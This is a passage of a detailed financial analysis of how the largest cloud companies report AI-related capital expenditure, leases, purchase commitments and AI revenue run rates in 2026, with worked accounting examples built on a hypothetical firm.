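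The gap between Alphabet's 65% and Microsoft's three quarters depends largely on how each company obtains its buildings, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft was buying relatively more chips. Alphabet's percentage leaves out leases, while Microsoft's total includes finance leases. If all of Microsoft's $7.4 billion of finance leases were for buildings, then servers and other short-lived assets made up about 90% of what it bought outright. Microsoft also rents a lot of its data-centre space, and neither percentage includes rent on operating leases.

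Meta's capital expenditure is the hardest of the four to divide between AI and other uses, because Meta has no cloud segment and uses nearly all its machines for its own products. News coverage often treats the whole amount as AI spending. Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026) described Meta's rising AI costs using a 55% increase in its total expenses, to $42 billion, which include the salaries of 75,000 people. In the same article, Microsoft attributed its capital expenditure to demand for its "cloud and AI offerings".

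Much of Meta's computing goes to choosing which posts and advertisements to show each user, so an estimate of its AI spending could be far higher if it includes this work. An engineer would call the software AI because it learns from data and can run on the same GPUs as a chatbot. But when Satya Nadella described Microsoft's machines in October 2025, he listed recommendation engines among the work that goes beyond generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

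### Two ways to estimate the share by subtraction

Fitzgerald's 2024 method for Microsoft treats capital expenditure above the usual 13% to 14% of revenue as AI spending, and it still works with the new figures. Microsoft had revenue of $92.3 billion in the third quarter, and 14% of that is $12.9 billion. Its capital expenditure above that level was $32.3 billion, or 71% of the total. Using 13% instead gives 73%, and using cash payments instead of Microsoft's own capital expenditure total gives between 67% and 70%.

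The method assumes that the ordinary business would still need capital expenditure of 13% to 14% of revenue. Higher component prices and faster growth in ordinary cloud services both make this too low, so the method overstates AI spending. Including Microsoft's AI sales in revenue has the opposite effect, because it raises the estimate of ordinary spending. After three years of rapid change, the old ratio is a weaker guide than it was in early 2024.

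A second estimate of the AI share uses only the growth in capital expenditure and covers all four companies. Their spending rose from about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $210 billion a year later. If spending on everything except AI stayed the same, the whole $96 billion increase was for AI. That is 46% of spending in the third quarter of 2026, not including what the companies were already spending on AI a year earlier.

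Most of the companies were already spending heavily on AI by 2025. If AI made up half of capital expenditure that year, its share in 2026 would be 73% if other spending stayed flat, or 67% if other spending grew by 20%. AI's share could fall below half only if other spending grew faster than AI spending, by more than 84% in a year. Nobody at the companies has described growth like that in other spending.

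These calculations support the executives' claim that most of the spending is for AI, though the starting share of one half is an assumption. They give much less support to Zitron's treatment of nearly all of it as AI spending. If a quarter to a third of the $210 billion is not for AI, counting that share as AI spending misclassifies $53 billion to $70 billion in three months.

### Why the split may have no exact answer

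Better disclosure would narrow these ranges, but part of the uncertainty would remain even for someone with full access to the companies' books.

Much of the equipment has no fixed use. Nadella said in October that Microsoft runs "one pool" of infrastructure and allocates it according to demand. A year earlier he said the same machines also served databases and streaming. An accountant could record what each machine did in a given month, but by then the purchase would already be in the accounts, and the machine might be used for something else the next month.

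The cost of a building is also hard to divide between AI and other uses. Suppose Larkfield builds a data centre for $1 billion, and AI servers take up 40% of the floor but use 80% of the electricity. Larkfield could reasonably attribute $400 million of the cost to AI based on floor space, or $800 million based on electricity. Electrical and cooling equipment accounts for much of the cost of a data centre, which favours the higher figure, but neither is wrong.

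CPUs have become harder to classify as companies sell more AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. To handle a customer's order, an agent might call on an AI model running on GPUs, then use CPUs to look up the stock in a database and run some ordinary code. In July, Nadella told analysts that CPUs were just as important as GPUs for running agents. In October, Hood said such work needed GPUs, CPUs, storage and memory together. She also expected capital expenditure to accelerate in the first half of 2027, and named CPUs before GPUs among the causes. Counting only GPUs as AI spending would miss much of that growth, while counting every CPU would include servers used only for work such as company payrolls.

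The companies have observed that AI customers also buy more ordinary cloud services, which suggests a still wider definition of AI spending. If AI led a customer to rent another database, then in one sense Amazon built the database server because of AI. On this definition, AI's share could be close to all of AWS's growth. But the revenue from those ordinary servers, and the expense of running them, would then also have to be attributed to AI. Comparing broadly defined AI revenue with narrowly defined AI spending would make the investment look better than it is, and the reverse would make it look worse.

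Rising prices also make it harder to tell how much of the spending is for AI. Memory chips hold the data that a processor is working on, and both AI servers and ordinary ones need them. In July, Hood said that higher component prices were part of that quarter's $41 billion, and in October she included "higher memory and storage costs" in her description of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets.

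Suppose Larkfield buys 10,000 servers a year at $30,000 each, of which $6,000 is for memory. If the price of memory triples, each server costs $42,000, and Larkfield's bill rises from $300 million to $420 million. Its capital expenditure grows by 40%, but it buys the same amount of computing power. If those are AI servers, the extra $120 million is AI spending but buys no extra AI capacity. If they are ordinary servers, attributing all growth in spending to AI would wrongly count the $120 million as AI spending.

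None of the four companies publishes how much of its spending increase came from higher prices. Hood thought component prices were affecting everyone about equally. If so, they would distort comparisons over time more than comparisons between the companies. An unknown part of the jump in Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets between July and October, from about $27 billion to $34 billion, must be due to prices.

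### Checking against Nvidia's sales

Chip sales provide a check that does not depend on how buyers describe their spending. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. Nearly all of that data-centre revenue, about $108 billion, is for AI.

If large cloud companies still account for about half of this, they spent about $54 billion with Nvidia in the quarter. Even if the four companies spent all of that $54 billion, it would be only 26% of their capital expenditure.

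The chips also need data centres to house them. If the companies spent $35 on data centres for every $65 on servers, as Alphabet did, then $54 billion of Nvidia equipment would go with about $29 billion of construction, for a total of $83 billion, or 39% of $210 billion. This rough figure leaves out AI chips not made by Nvidia. The growth calculation gave 67% to 73%, which is about $60 billion to $70 billion more. Chips from other suppliers, along with the servers and buildings around them, would have to account for most of the difference.

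Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft accounted for 18% or 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, depending on the method. Applied to the latest quarter, those shares imply that Microsoft spent $19 billion to $23 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products, or 43% to 50% of its capital expenditure. That would leave $11 billion to $15 billion of its spending on short-lived assets for CPUs, memory, storage, networks and AI chips from other makers. Once the cost of the buildings and other equipment around the chips is included, the result is consistent with the estimate that about 70% of Microsoft's capital expenditure is for AI. The same calculation for Meta, with shares of 11% and 13%, gives $12 billion to $14 billion, or 34% to 40% of its capital expenditure.

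The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's sales to fit the companies' capital expenditure. The estimates are also for 2025 or earlier, and a company's share can shift by several percentage points in a year.

Nvidia's filings could give more independent evidence, because companies have to disclose customers that account for 10% or more of their revenue. For Nvidia, that threshold is now about $11.6 billion a quarter. Based on Epoch AI's shares, Microsoft would easily pass it and Meta would only just reach it. But the filings don't name these customers, and Nvidia sells much of its equipment through manufacturers that assemble servers, so a disclosed customer may supply several cloud companies. Fitzgerald's identification of Microsoft in the 2024 accounts was plausible partly because no other buyer was likely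 to be that large. Several companies now spend over $30 billion a quarter, so an unnamed customer with 12% of Nvidia's revenue could be any of them.

The largest part of AI chip spending missing from Nvidia's revenue is what the companies pay manufacturers to make their own chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Jassy said in February that Trainium was fully subscribed and that he expected customers to have committed to nearly all of the next version by the middle of the year. Microsoft is installing its own Maia chips as well as processors from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor.

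Spending on TPUs is hard to trace even in Alphabet's own accounts. Alphabet has begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies, and it counts the parts for these as inventory (goods held for sale). Buying the parts reduced its free cash flow in the third quarter but did not add to its capital expenditure. Even if outsiders knew how many TPUs Google had ordered, they would still have to work out how many it was keeping for its own use.

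Leased GPUs cause another mismatch. Microsoft gets some of its computing power from other operators that buy GPUs and lease them to it. When the lease is a finance lease, Microsoft's capital expenditure includes the GPUs, although Nvidia sold them to the operator. Estimates of Microsoft's direct chip purchases will then be too low to explain its spending. Many of Nvidia's other customers, including governments and businesses that run their own data centres, have no connection with the four companies.

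Timing also has a large effect on the estimate, because Nvidia's revenue is doubling every year. Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, about a month after the others'. Its chips may also spend weeks at a server manufacturer before a cloud company receives them, and the companies that count only cash will record them later still. If chips take three months to reach the buyer's accounts, the right comparison is with Nvidia's previous quarter, when its data-centre revenue would have been about $91 billion, assuming steady growth. Microsoft's estimated purchases then fall to between $16 billion and $19 billion, or 36% to 42% of its capital expenditure.

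## Spending that the capital expenditure figure leaves out

In April 2026, Amy Hood forecast that Microsoft's capital expenditure for the calendar year would be roughly $190 billion, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. In July she lowered the forecast to about $175 billion and said the company's plans were otherwise unchanged. In October she lowered it again, to about $170 billion, which was $20 billion, or 11%, below the April forecast. About $15 billion of the reduction came from a new estimate of how long buildings last, and $5 billion from late suppliers. Hood did not attribute either cut to a decision to build less.

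### How a new estimate removed $15 billion

On July 1, Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, citing its operating history and how long it expects to use them. This lowers yearly depreciation on the buildings Microsoft owns. The change matters more for the buildings it rents, because a building's expected life helps determine whether its lease is classified as a finance lease or an operating lease.

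Under US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these conditions on the day it starts:

- The tenant will own the asset at the end.
- The tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy it.
- The lease lasts for the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
- The payments, discounted to present value, amount to substantially all of what the asset is worth.
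- The asset is so specialised that the landlord would have no other use for it afterwards.

Any other lease is an operating lease. Companies commonly take "major part" to mean 75% and "substantially all" to mean 90%.

If a lease counts as a finance lease when it covers at least 75% of a building's life, the threshold is 11¼ years for a building with a 15-year life and 18¾ years for one with a 25-year life. Microsoft's finance leases had an average of 13 years left in June, so many new leases of similar length probably fall between the two thresholds.

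Suppose a company called Larkfield rents a data centre worth $1 billion for 15 years at $80 million a year. Discounted at 4.5%, the average rate on Microsoft's finance leases, the payments are worth $859 million, or 86% of the building's value. That is below the 90% that would make it a finance lease, so the classification depends on how much of the building's life the lease covers. If Larkfield expects the building to last 15 years, the lease covers its whole life and is a finance lease. Larkfield would then add $859 million to its capital expenditure in the quarter the lease starts, if it counts finance leases the way Microsoft does. If it expects the building to last 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of its life, which is too little to make it a finance lease, and Larkfield adds nothing. At a rent of $90 million a year, the payments would be worth 97% of the building's value, and the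 lease would be a finance lease on either estimate.

The $15 billion is the difference between two rounded forecasts. If Hood rounded each to the nearest $5 billion, the true difference could be from $10 billion to $20 billion. The $15 billion also covers only the second half of 2026. In April, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS estimated that the $190 billion forecast implied about $120 billion of spending in that half, so the new estimate removed roughly an eighth of that spending.

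Microsoft was also leasing more. It still recorded $7.4 billion of finance leases in the third quarter. Adding the $15 billion brings the half-year total to over $22 billion on the old estimate, before any finance leases in the fourth quarter. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's new finance leases came to $24.6 billion.

Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff also attributed the drop from $190 billion to $175 billion to the leases and expected only a "minimal boost" to profit margins, CFO Dive reported. In its analysis of Microsoft's leases, btw.media cautions that a longer useful life is an accounting judgement and does not guarantee that every site will stay productive for 25 years.

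The change makes free cash flow, another closely watched figure, look worse, which is a reason to doubt that it is an attempt to make spending seem smaller. When Microsoft pays rent on a finance lease, only the interest part reduces cash from operations. The rest counts as financing, which free cash flow excludes. Rent on an operating lease reduces cash from operations in full. In Larkfield's first year, the $80 million rent would lower free cash flow by about $39 million under a finance lease and by the full $80 million under an operating lease.

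Leases that started before July keep their old classification, so Microsoft's capital expenditure is now hard to compare with earlier years. Calculated on the same basis as in April, Microsoft's October forecast would be about $185 billion, and the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 would be $735 billion to $755 billion instead of $720 billion to $740 billion.

### Where the other spending appears

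Leases are one of several ways in which the companies obtain computing power without counting it, or without counting it yet, as capital expenditure.

| Route | Where a reader finds it | When it enters capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases | Lease note | Never |
| Leases not yet started | Lease note, or a table of commitments | At the start, if they are finance leases and the company counts those |
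| Purchase commitments | Note on commitments, or management's commentary on cash needs | When the equipment arrives or the company pays for it |
| Capacity rented from smaller cloud firms | No line of its own | Only if the contract is a finance lease |
| Joint ventures | Notes on investments and commitments | Usually never for the buildings, on purchase for the servers |

If Alphabet had made Microsoft's change of estimate, its capital expenditure would have stayed the same, because Alphabet counts only cash purchases.

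### Leases that have started and leases that have not

Until July, Microsoft's capital expenditure figure left out little by excluding operating leases. Those that started in the year to June 2026 added $4.6 billion of assets, about 3% of what Microsoft spent on purchases and finance leases together. Microsoft expected to reclassify more than three times as much, $15 billion, as operating leases over six months. Operating leases appear on the balance sheet, and the lease note gives the value of the new ones each year. Adding that value to capital expenditure gives a measure closer to the old one, though it will include some offices and other leases that were always operating leases.

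Leases that have not yet started are much larger. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of them in June 2026, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. They start between the 2027 and 2033 financial years and last from one to 20 years, so the last payments could fall in the 2050s.

btw.media points out that the increase of $236.4 billion is not the value of the leases Microsoft signed during the year, because some older leases started and dropped out of the total. The lease note allows a rough correction. Leases worth about $29 billion started during the year, so Microsoft must have signed or enlarged something like $265 billion of leases, plus whatever replaced any that it cancelled.

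The $329.1 billion Microsoft has committed to leases that have not yet started includes interest. Microsoft's table of obligations lists $443.5 billion of future lease payments, including interest. Of that, $114.4 billion is for leases that have already started, which leaves the $329.1 billion. On finance leases that have already started, Microsoft's debt is about 74% of the remaining payments. At the same ratio, the unstarted leases would be worth about $244 billion when they start. This figure is better to compare with the price of a building, but only the part that Microsoft classes as finance leases would enter its capital expenditure.

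btw.media also lists what Microsoft leaves out: the locations, the landlords, the power supply, the amount starting each year and the share that still depends on conditions. A reader can recover one piece of the schedule by subtraction. Of the $329.1 billion, about $19.2 billion is due by June 2027, or 6%.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, mentions in passing that Amazon's leases that have not yet started have reportedly reached $165 billion. Amazon also rents warehouses and aircraft, so the total is a poor guide to its AI plans unless a reader can separate out the data centre leases.

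### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is an order a company has placed but not yet received, or a longer contract to buy a minimum amount. Alphabet had $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" at the end of September, in addition to its $924 billion of purchase commitments, according to remarks from its October call that Fitzgerald quotes. The $152 billion presumably includes the data-centre and energy leases in its 10-Q that had not yet started.

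The $924 billion is more than four and a half times Alphabet's expected capital expenditure for 2026, but Alphabet described the contracts as multiyear agreements covering technical infrastructure, inventory and energy. Spending on inventory and energy does not count as capital expenditure.

Microsoft's purchase commitments were only $194.1 billion in June, with $169.0 billion of that due within a year. It had committed another $34.6 billion to construction. Including leases that had not yet started, Microsoft's total was about $558 billion, roughly half of Alphabet's $1,076 billion. The two companies' figures are from dates three months apart, and the categories may not match. Still, Microsoft relies far more on leases and Alphabet on long purchase contracts, so comparing only one kind of commitment would badly understate one company's total.

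Hood said Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors if demand changed, but these commitments could make that expensive for about a year. The $169.0 billion includes take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer has to pay whether or not it takes the goods. Hood's assurance is more plausible after that year, since only $25.1 billion of Microsoft's purchase commitments fell due after June 2027.

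Microsoft also spends money on components before it owns the servers they go into. In June, it was owed $27.8 billion from arrangements to help buy server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. It had also set aside $11.3 billion of investments under an agreement with a supplier. The cash-flow statement records the spending on components under "other investing" rather than capital expenditure. The outflow in that row grew by $22.2 billion over the year, mainly because of components.

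### Capacity rented from smaller cloud firms

October's $5 billion cut came from delays at neoclouds, smaller cloud firms that rent GPUs to Microsoft. Some GPU computing contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. Microsoft expects its capital expenditure to grow faster then, as the late capacity arrives. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider investigation that used satellite images, attributes the delays to slow data-centre construction at the neoclouds.

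Microsoft must have expected to count at least some of the contracts, worth around $5 billion, as finance leases. If it had planned to treat them all as operating leases or services, the delay behind the October cut would not have changed its capital expenditure.

This fits the lease test. Microsoft depreciates servers over two to six years. A five-year lease on servers that should last six years covers 83% of their life and would normally be a finance lease, while a four-year lease covers 67% and could be an operating lease. July's longer useful lives apply only to buildings, so they move data-centre leases out of capital expenditure but don't change how most GPU leases are classified.

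Some of these contracts are for services rather than leases. A contract is a lease only if the customer controls particular machines. If a neocloud can run Microsoft's work on any machines it likes, Microsoft is buying a service and records the bills as running costs. Any minimum it has promised to pay counts as a purchase commitment. A thousand rented GPUs could appear in capital expenditure, in the operating lease figures or only in the cost of providing cloud services, depending on the contract. No line in the accounts combines these, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power Microsoft rents.

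Bloomberg and CNBC have reported that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with these suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). One AI cloud firm, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion of annualized revenue into 2027. Microsoft can also lose business because of delays. Sean notes that Anthropic may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

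### Meta's joint ventures

Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has agreed to provide 20% of the money, about $8.2 billion, and to rent the sites, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Outside investors supply the other 80%, about $32.8 billion. If Meta had built both sites itself, that $32.8 billion would have been part of its capital expenditure over the years of construction. It equals nearly a quarter of the capital expenditure Meta expects in 2026.

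Fitzgerald did not know whether Meta's 20% would appear in its capital expenditure. It probably will not, because companies normally record cash put into a venture they do not control as an investment, on a separate line of the cash-flow statement from purchases of property and equipment.

Meta owns 20% of the venture behind its Louisiana project, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it said it had signed operating leases for the whole campus, with a first term of four years and options to extend. It also gave the venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time, it may have to make a payment based on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap.

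Four years is a small part of a data centre's life, so the leases do not meet the length condition unless Meta is reasonably certain to renew them. The guarantee counts towards the 90% condition, together with the rent, so the cap helps to keep the leases from being classed as finance leases. The cap also determines how much of the risk Meta has kept. Without a guarantee, Meta could leave after four years and the investors would bear any fall in the value of a very large building in rural Louisiana. The arrangement would be close to Meta borrowing the money itself if the guarantee were unlimited.

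The venture pays for the buildings and for long-lived equipment such as power and cooling. Meta has to fill the buildings with servers, which will count toward its capital expenditure as usual. Meta's spending on servers could therefore rise faster than its spending on buildings even if it isn't building less.

### Why these sums do not belong in the capital expenditure total

Adding all this to the $210 billion of quarterly capital expenditure would not give the true cost of AI. The Larkfield example illustrates most of the reasons. Suppose that in 2026 Larkfield has capital expenditure of $10 billion, orders $4 billion of servers for 2027 and signs the 15-year data-centre lease, which starts in 2028 and will cost $1.2 billion in rent. These add up to $15.2 billion.

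The servers arrive in 2027, and Larkfield includes them in that year's capital expenditure, so adding commitments to spending every year counts the servers twice. The lease commits Larkfield to paying rent until 2042, and about $340 million of the $1.2 billion is interest. In 2026, Larkfield has not paid for either the servers or the lease.

Microsoft may never pay for some of its leases. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled a UK data-centre project with Nscale in October. Some of Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases also depend on conditions that the landlords may not meet.

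Adding up several companies' capital expenditure creates more double counting. When a neocloud buys $1 billion of GPUs and leases them to Microsoft under a finance lease, both companies can record the same machines as capital expenditure. Estimates of worldwide AI spending that include both neoclouds and the four large companies have to remove this overlap.

A reader can fairly add up payments that are due in the same year. In the year to June 2027, Microsoft has to pay $169.0 billion on purchase commitments, $29.8 billion on construction and $32.4 billion on leases, or $231 billion in all. Its operations brought in $182.9 billion of cash the year before. Hood still expects positive free cash flow for the year, which is possible if cash from operations keeps growing by more than $40 billion a year, as it did in the year to June 2026. Some of the commitments, such as operating lease rent,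 are also costs that Microsoft already subtracts when it calculates cash from operations.

### Ordinary leasing or opaque financing

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters (2026) in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was concerned that stress in one part of the system would become more likely to spread. Much of this criticism does not apply to the large companies' own leases and commitments.

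Companies have long rented buildings, and shops and airlines rely heavily on leases. Since 2019, US rules have required listed companies to put operating leases on the balance sheet once they start, which removed the simplest way to hide them. Microsoft reports its unstarted leases in an audited note. Hood announced the change in useful lives, explained its effect on the forecast and gave the new total in the same few sentences, so anyone who had the April figure could work out the $15 billion. The bonds that the largest cloud companies are issuing, over $300 billion of them in 2026, are even easier to see.

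Microsoft gives a single total for leases with start dates spread over seven years, so investors cannot judge how much is due soon or how much the company could still avoid paying. Companies could publish a yearly schedule without revealing much to competitors.

The Bank's description fits the companies on the other side of the contracts much better. A developer typically borrows to build a data centre, and its lenders count on the rent that Microsoft has promised. A neocloud may borrow against a similar contract to buy GPUs. Microsoft does not owe these debts, so even complete notes to its accounts would not show them. Yet the lenders would be among the first to lose money if Microsoft cancelled a project or chose not to renew a lease. Nscale's plan to go public was in doubt within days of the cancellation, although the project was a tiny part of Microsoft's spending.

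Meta's ventures are harder to classify. Meta did not hide the arrangement, because it announced the guarantee publicly. But the guarantee divides the risk between Meta and the outside investors according to what a huge data centre will be worth years from now, which nobody knows. Meta will probably renew the leases and pay nothing under the guarantee if AI computing is still scarce in the 2030s. If it is plentiful, Meta could have to pay at the same time as its other data centres are losing value.

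## The AI revenue figures that the companies choose to publish

Outsiders can get some information about AI spending from cash-flow statements and lease notes, but for AI revenue they depend almost entirely on what executives choose to announce. In 2026 Microsoft and Amazon have each published a dollar figure for their AI business. Alphabet gives growth rates but no dollar amounts, and Meta mostly describes what AI does for its advertising.

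The amounts in the table are annual run rates, meaning the revenue of a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a year.

| Announced | Company | Run rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Amazon | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton chips |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Over $15 billion | AI revenue of AWS |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro chips |
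| April 2026 | Microsoft | Over $37 billion, up 123% | "Our AI business" |
| April 2026 | Microsoft | Over $450 million | LinkedIn's AI agents for recruiters |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Over $25 billion | AI business of AWS |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Over $25 billion | Chips business |

On the April call, Satya Nadella described Microsoft's $37 billion AI total as "ARR". Many software companies use that abbreviation for annual recurring revenue, which counts only subscriptions. Amy Hood called the same figure an "annual revenue run rate", which is a broader term and probably what Microsoft meant. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have updated its AI total in October.

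### What a run rate measures

AWS's overall run rate is the easiest to check, because Amazon also reports the sales behind it. Amazon announced a run rate of $184 billion, which is four times AWS's sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS's sales in the twelve months to September were about $161 billion, with quarterly sales of roughly $35.5 billion, $37.6 billion, $42.2 billion and $46.0 billion. The run rate is 14% higher because it multiplies the largest of those quarters by four.

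The faster revenue grows, the more the run rate exceeds the past year's revenue. Microsoft's $37 billion run rate equals about $9.25 billion a quarter. If its AI revenue grew 123% over the year at a steady pace, it rose about 22% each quarter, and revenue in the three earlier quarters was roughly $7.6 billion, $6.2 billion and $5.1 billion. The year's total would then be about $28 billion, and the run rate would be almost a third higher than that total.

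If growth continues, a run rate understates revenue for the year ahead. At the same pace of growth, Microsoft's AI business would bring in about $63 billion over the following four quarters, so an executive who expects this can fairly regard the $37 billion run rate as cautious. A figure closer to $28 billion is better for comparing AI revenue with the past year's capital spending.

The distortion is larger for AWS. Its AI run rates of "over $15 billion" and "over $25 billion" work out to $3.75 billion for the first quarter and $6.25 billion for the second. If neither of the two quarters before that brought in more than $3.75 billion, AWS earned at most $17.5 billion from AI in the year to June, and the $25 billion run rate is at least 43% higher. This treats both run rates as exact, which they aren't, but small corrections would not close a gap of that size.

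Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has explained which period it multiplied to get its annual AI figure, though Amazon uses the full quarter for AWS as a whole. If Microsoft multiplied March by twelve instead of the quarter by four, the quarter's AI revenue was about $8.7 billion, because at that rate of growth March would have been about 7% above the quarter's monthly average.

### How much of each business is AI

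Microsoft's revenue in the March quarter was $82.9 billion, so AI made up about 11% of it. AI supplied a much larger share of the growth, roughly 40% on these figures. A 123% increase in the AI run rate implies that it was about $16.6 billion a year earlier, or just over $4 billion a quarter. AI revenue therefore rose by about $5 billion, while total quarterly revenue rose by about $12.6 billion.

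AWS's total run rate in the first quarter was $150 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), so AI was about 10% of the business. In July, Amazon (2026) reported run rates of $25 billion for AI and $169 billion for AWS, which put AI's share at 15%. AI added about $10 billion to the run rate between the two announcements, and the rest of AWS added about $9 billion. AI therefore accounted for about half of AWS's growth in the second quarter, or more if some customers bought ordinary computing because of AI.

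These percentages are not comparable between the companies because Microsoft's 11% is a share of everything it sells, including Windows and Xbox, whereas AWS's 15% is a share of the cloud segment alone. AI was about 3% of Amazon's total second-quarter sales of $200.6 billion.

In his April letter, Andy Jassy compared AWS's AI business with early AWS. Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had a run rate of $58 million, while its AI business was nearly 260 times larger three years into what he called the AI wave. The arithmetic is right, but early AWS had to find its customers from nothing, and the AI business could sell to the customers of a $142 billion cloud company. The AI business also spent vastly more. The ratio shows how quickly customers took up AI, but it is very weak evidence of whether the AI business will grow as AWS did.

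### What might be inside the totals

Microsoft did not define "our AI business" on the April call. Several kinds of sale could belong in it, and they raise different difficulties.

Subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot are the most obvious candidate. The product had over 20 million paid seats in April. Assuming each seat brought in $20 a month after discounts, that would be $4.8 billion a year, or 13% of the $37 billion. But Microsoft now also sells Copilot in a larger package, E7, with security tools, software for managing AI agents and the older E5 office suite. In July, Microsoft told analysts that hundreds of enterprise customers had bought millions of E7 seats. Customers pay one price for the package, so Microsoft has to decide how much of it to count as AI revenue. It could count the whole price, the separate price of Copilot, or something in between.

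Rented chips are another part, since a customer who rents GPUs to train a model is plainly buying AI. But AI agents also need ordinary processors, and in his letter Jassy counts much of what AI customers buy as "non-AI services". That narrow definition probably keeps AWS's AI figure down. If Microsoft's definition is wider, some of the difference between $37 billion and $15 billion in April was due to the definitions.

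Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, such as the Anthropic and OpenAI models on Bedrock. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use one of these models, and the cloud company passes $70 to the developer. The cloud company might book $100 of revenue (gross) or only the $30 it keeps (net). In this example, gross booking more than triples its AI revenue without changing its profit in dollars, so two companies that book such sales differently could announce very different run rates for the same business.

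Payments from OpenAI also make the total harder to interpret. Microsoft's reported revenue from OpenAI includes a share of OpenAI's sales as well as computing fees, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft may reasonably call that share AI revenue, but a royalty on ChatGPT subscriptions isn't a sale of AI services by Microsoft. Some of the computing that OpenAI rents is also fairly ordinary. In July, Nadella listed OpenAI among the customers using Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processor.

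The totals should exclude the companies' own use of AI. When Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, the revenue comes from the Copilot subscription, so adding an internal charge for the computing would count the same business twice. Nothing suggests that Microsoft did this in its $37 billion, but it has not published its definition, so outsiders cannot rule it out. Amazon has published one figure, for chips, that does treat AWS as a paying customer.

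### Amazon's chip figure is not AI revenue

In February, Amazon gave a combined run rate of over $10 billion for its Trainium and Graviton chips. By April the figure was over $20 billion, but Amazon (2026) had also added Nitro, a networking part in AWS's servers. In remarks that Amazon published after its call, Jassy said the chips business grew nearly 40% in the first quarter, which implies a starting point of about $14 billion. So roughly $4 billion of the apparent growth must come from adding Nitro, or from the imprecision of "over $10 billion".

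Amazon earns this money when customers rent servers that contain its chips. Much of it has nothing to do with AI. Graviton runs ordinary websites and databases, and 98% of the thousand largest customers of EC2, AWS's main server-rental service, use it. The chip figure also leaves out a good deal of AI revenue, because AWS rents out Nvidia's chips too. Trainium rentals presumably belong in both the AI figure and the chip figure, so the two run rates that Amazon announced in July, each over $25 billion, overlap and can't be added together to get $50 billion.

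In April, Jassy said that the chips business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it stood alone and sold the chips it made that year to AWS and other companies. This is much higher than $20 billion for two reasons. A chip maker books the full price of a chip when it sells it, while AWS collects rent over several years. Also, most of the hypothetical sales would be to AWS, and Amazon's accounts do not count sales within the company as revenue. Jassy used the $50 billion figure to compare Amazon's chip output with that of other chip makers. It is useful for that, but it does not measure what Amazon earns from customers.

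Amazon may start selling Trainium hardware. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that the company intends to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027. He also expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so whether that forecast includes hardware sales will matter for 2028.

### What replaced the totals

After April, Microsoft stopped giving a total and instead gave growth rates for individual products. In July it reported that revenue from Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, had more than doubled in a year. It also said that revenue from GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". This probably means that revenue rose more than 60% from the previous quarter, although the phrase could also describe a change in the growth rate. Microsoft began charging GitHub Copilot customers by usage during the same quarter,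 so part of the increase may have come from the new prices.

Microsoft changed its measures again in October. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company did not update the number of Copilot users. Nadella said instead that the number of customers using credits under usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% in the quarter, and that daily users were up by nearly 50%. Investors could not compare either figure with the earlier seat counts, which were 20 million in April and 30 million in July.

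Microsoft also cut its reporting segments from three to two. The larger, Agents and Infra, combines Azure with Microsoft 365 subscriptions and had revenue of $76.8 billion, 83% of the company's total, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release. This makes it a poorer guide to AI than the former Intelligent Cloud segment, though Microsoft now publishes quarterly revenue for Azure, which partly makes up for this.

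Azure's growth rose from 40% in the March quarter to 48% in the September quarter, so the missing total is not a sign of falling sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, the same share that its whole AI business had in March. If Microsoft counts everything it earns from OpenAI as AI revenue, its annual AI run rate had reached at least $40 billion by September, before counting Copilot.

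Nadella may have moved away from publishing one big number because a total that depended heavily on OpenAI would have fit poorly with his message to investors. On the October call he dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" and said he wanted a broad base of businesses. This is a guess about his motives. The explanation may simply be that Microsoft never promised to publish the figure regularly.

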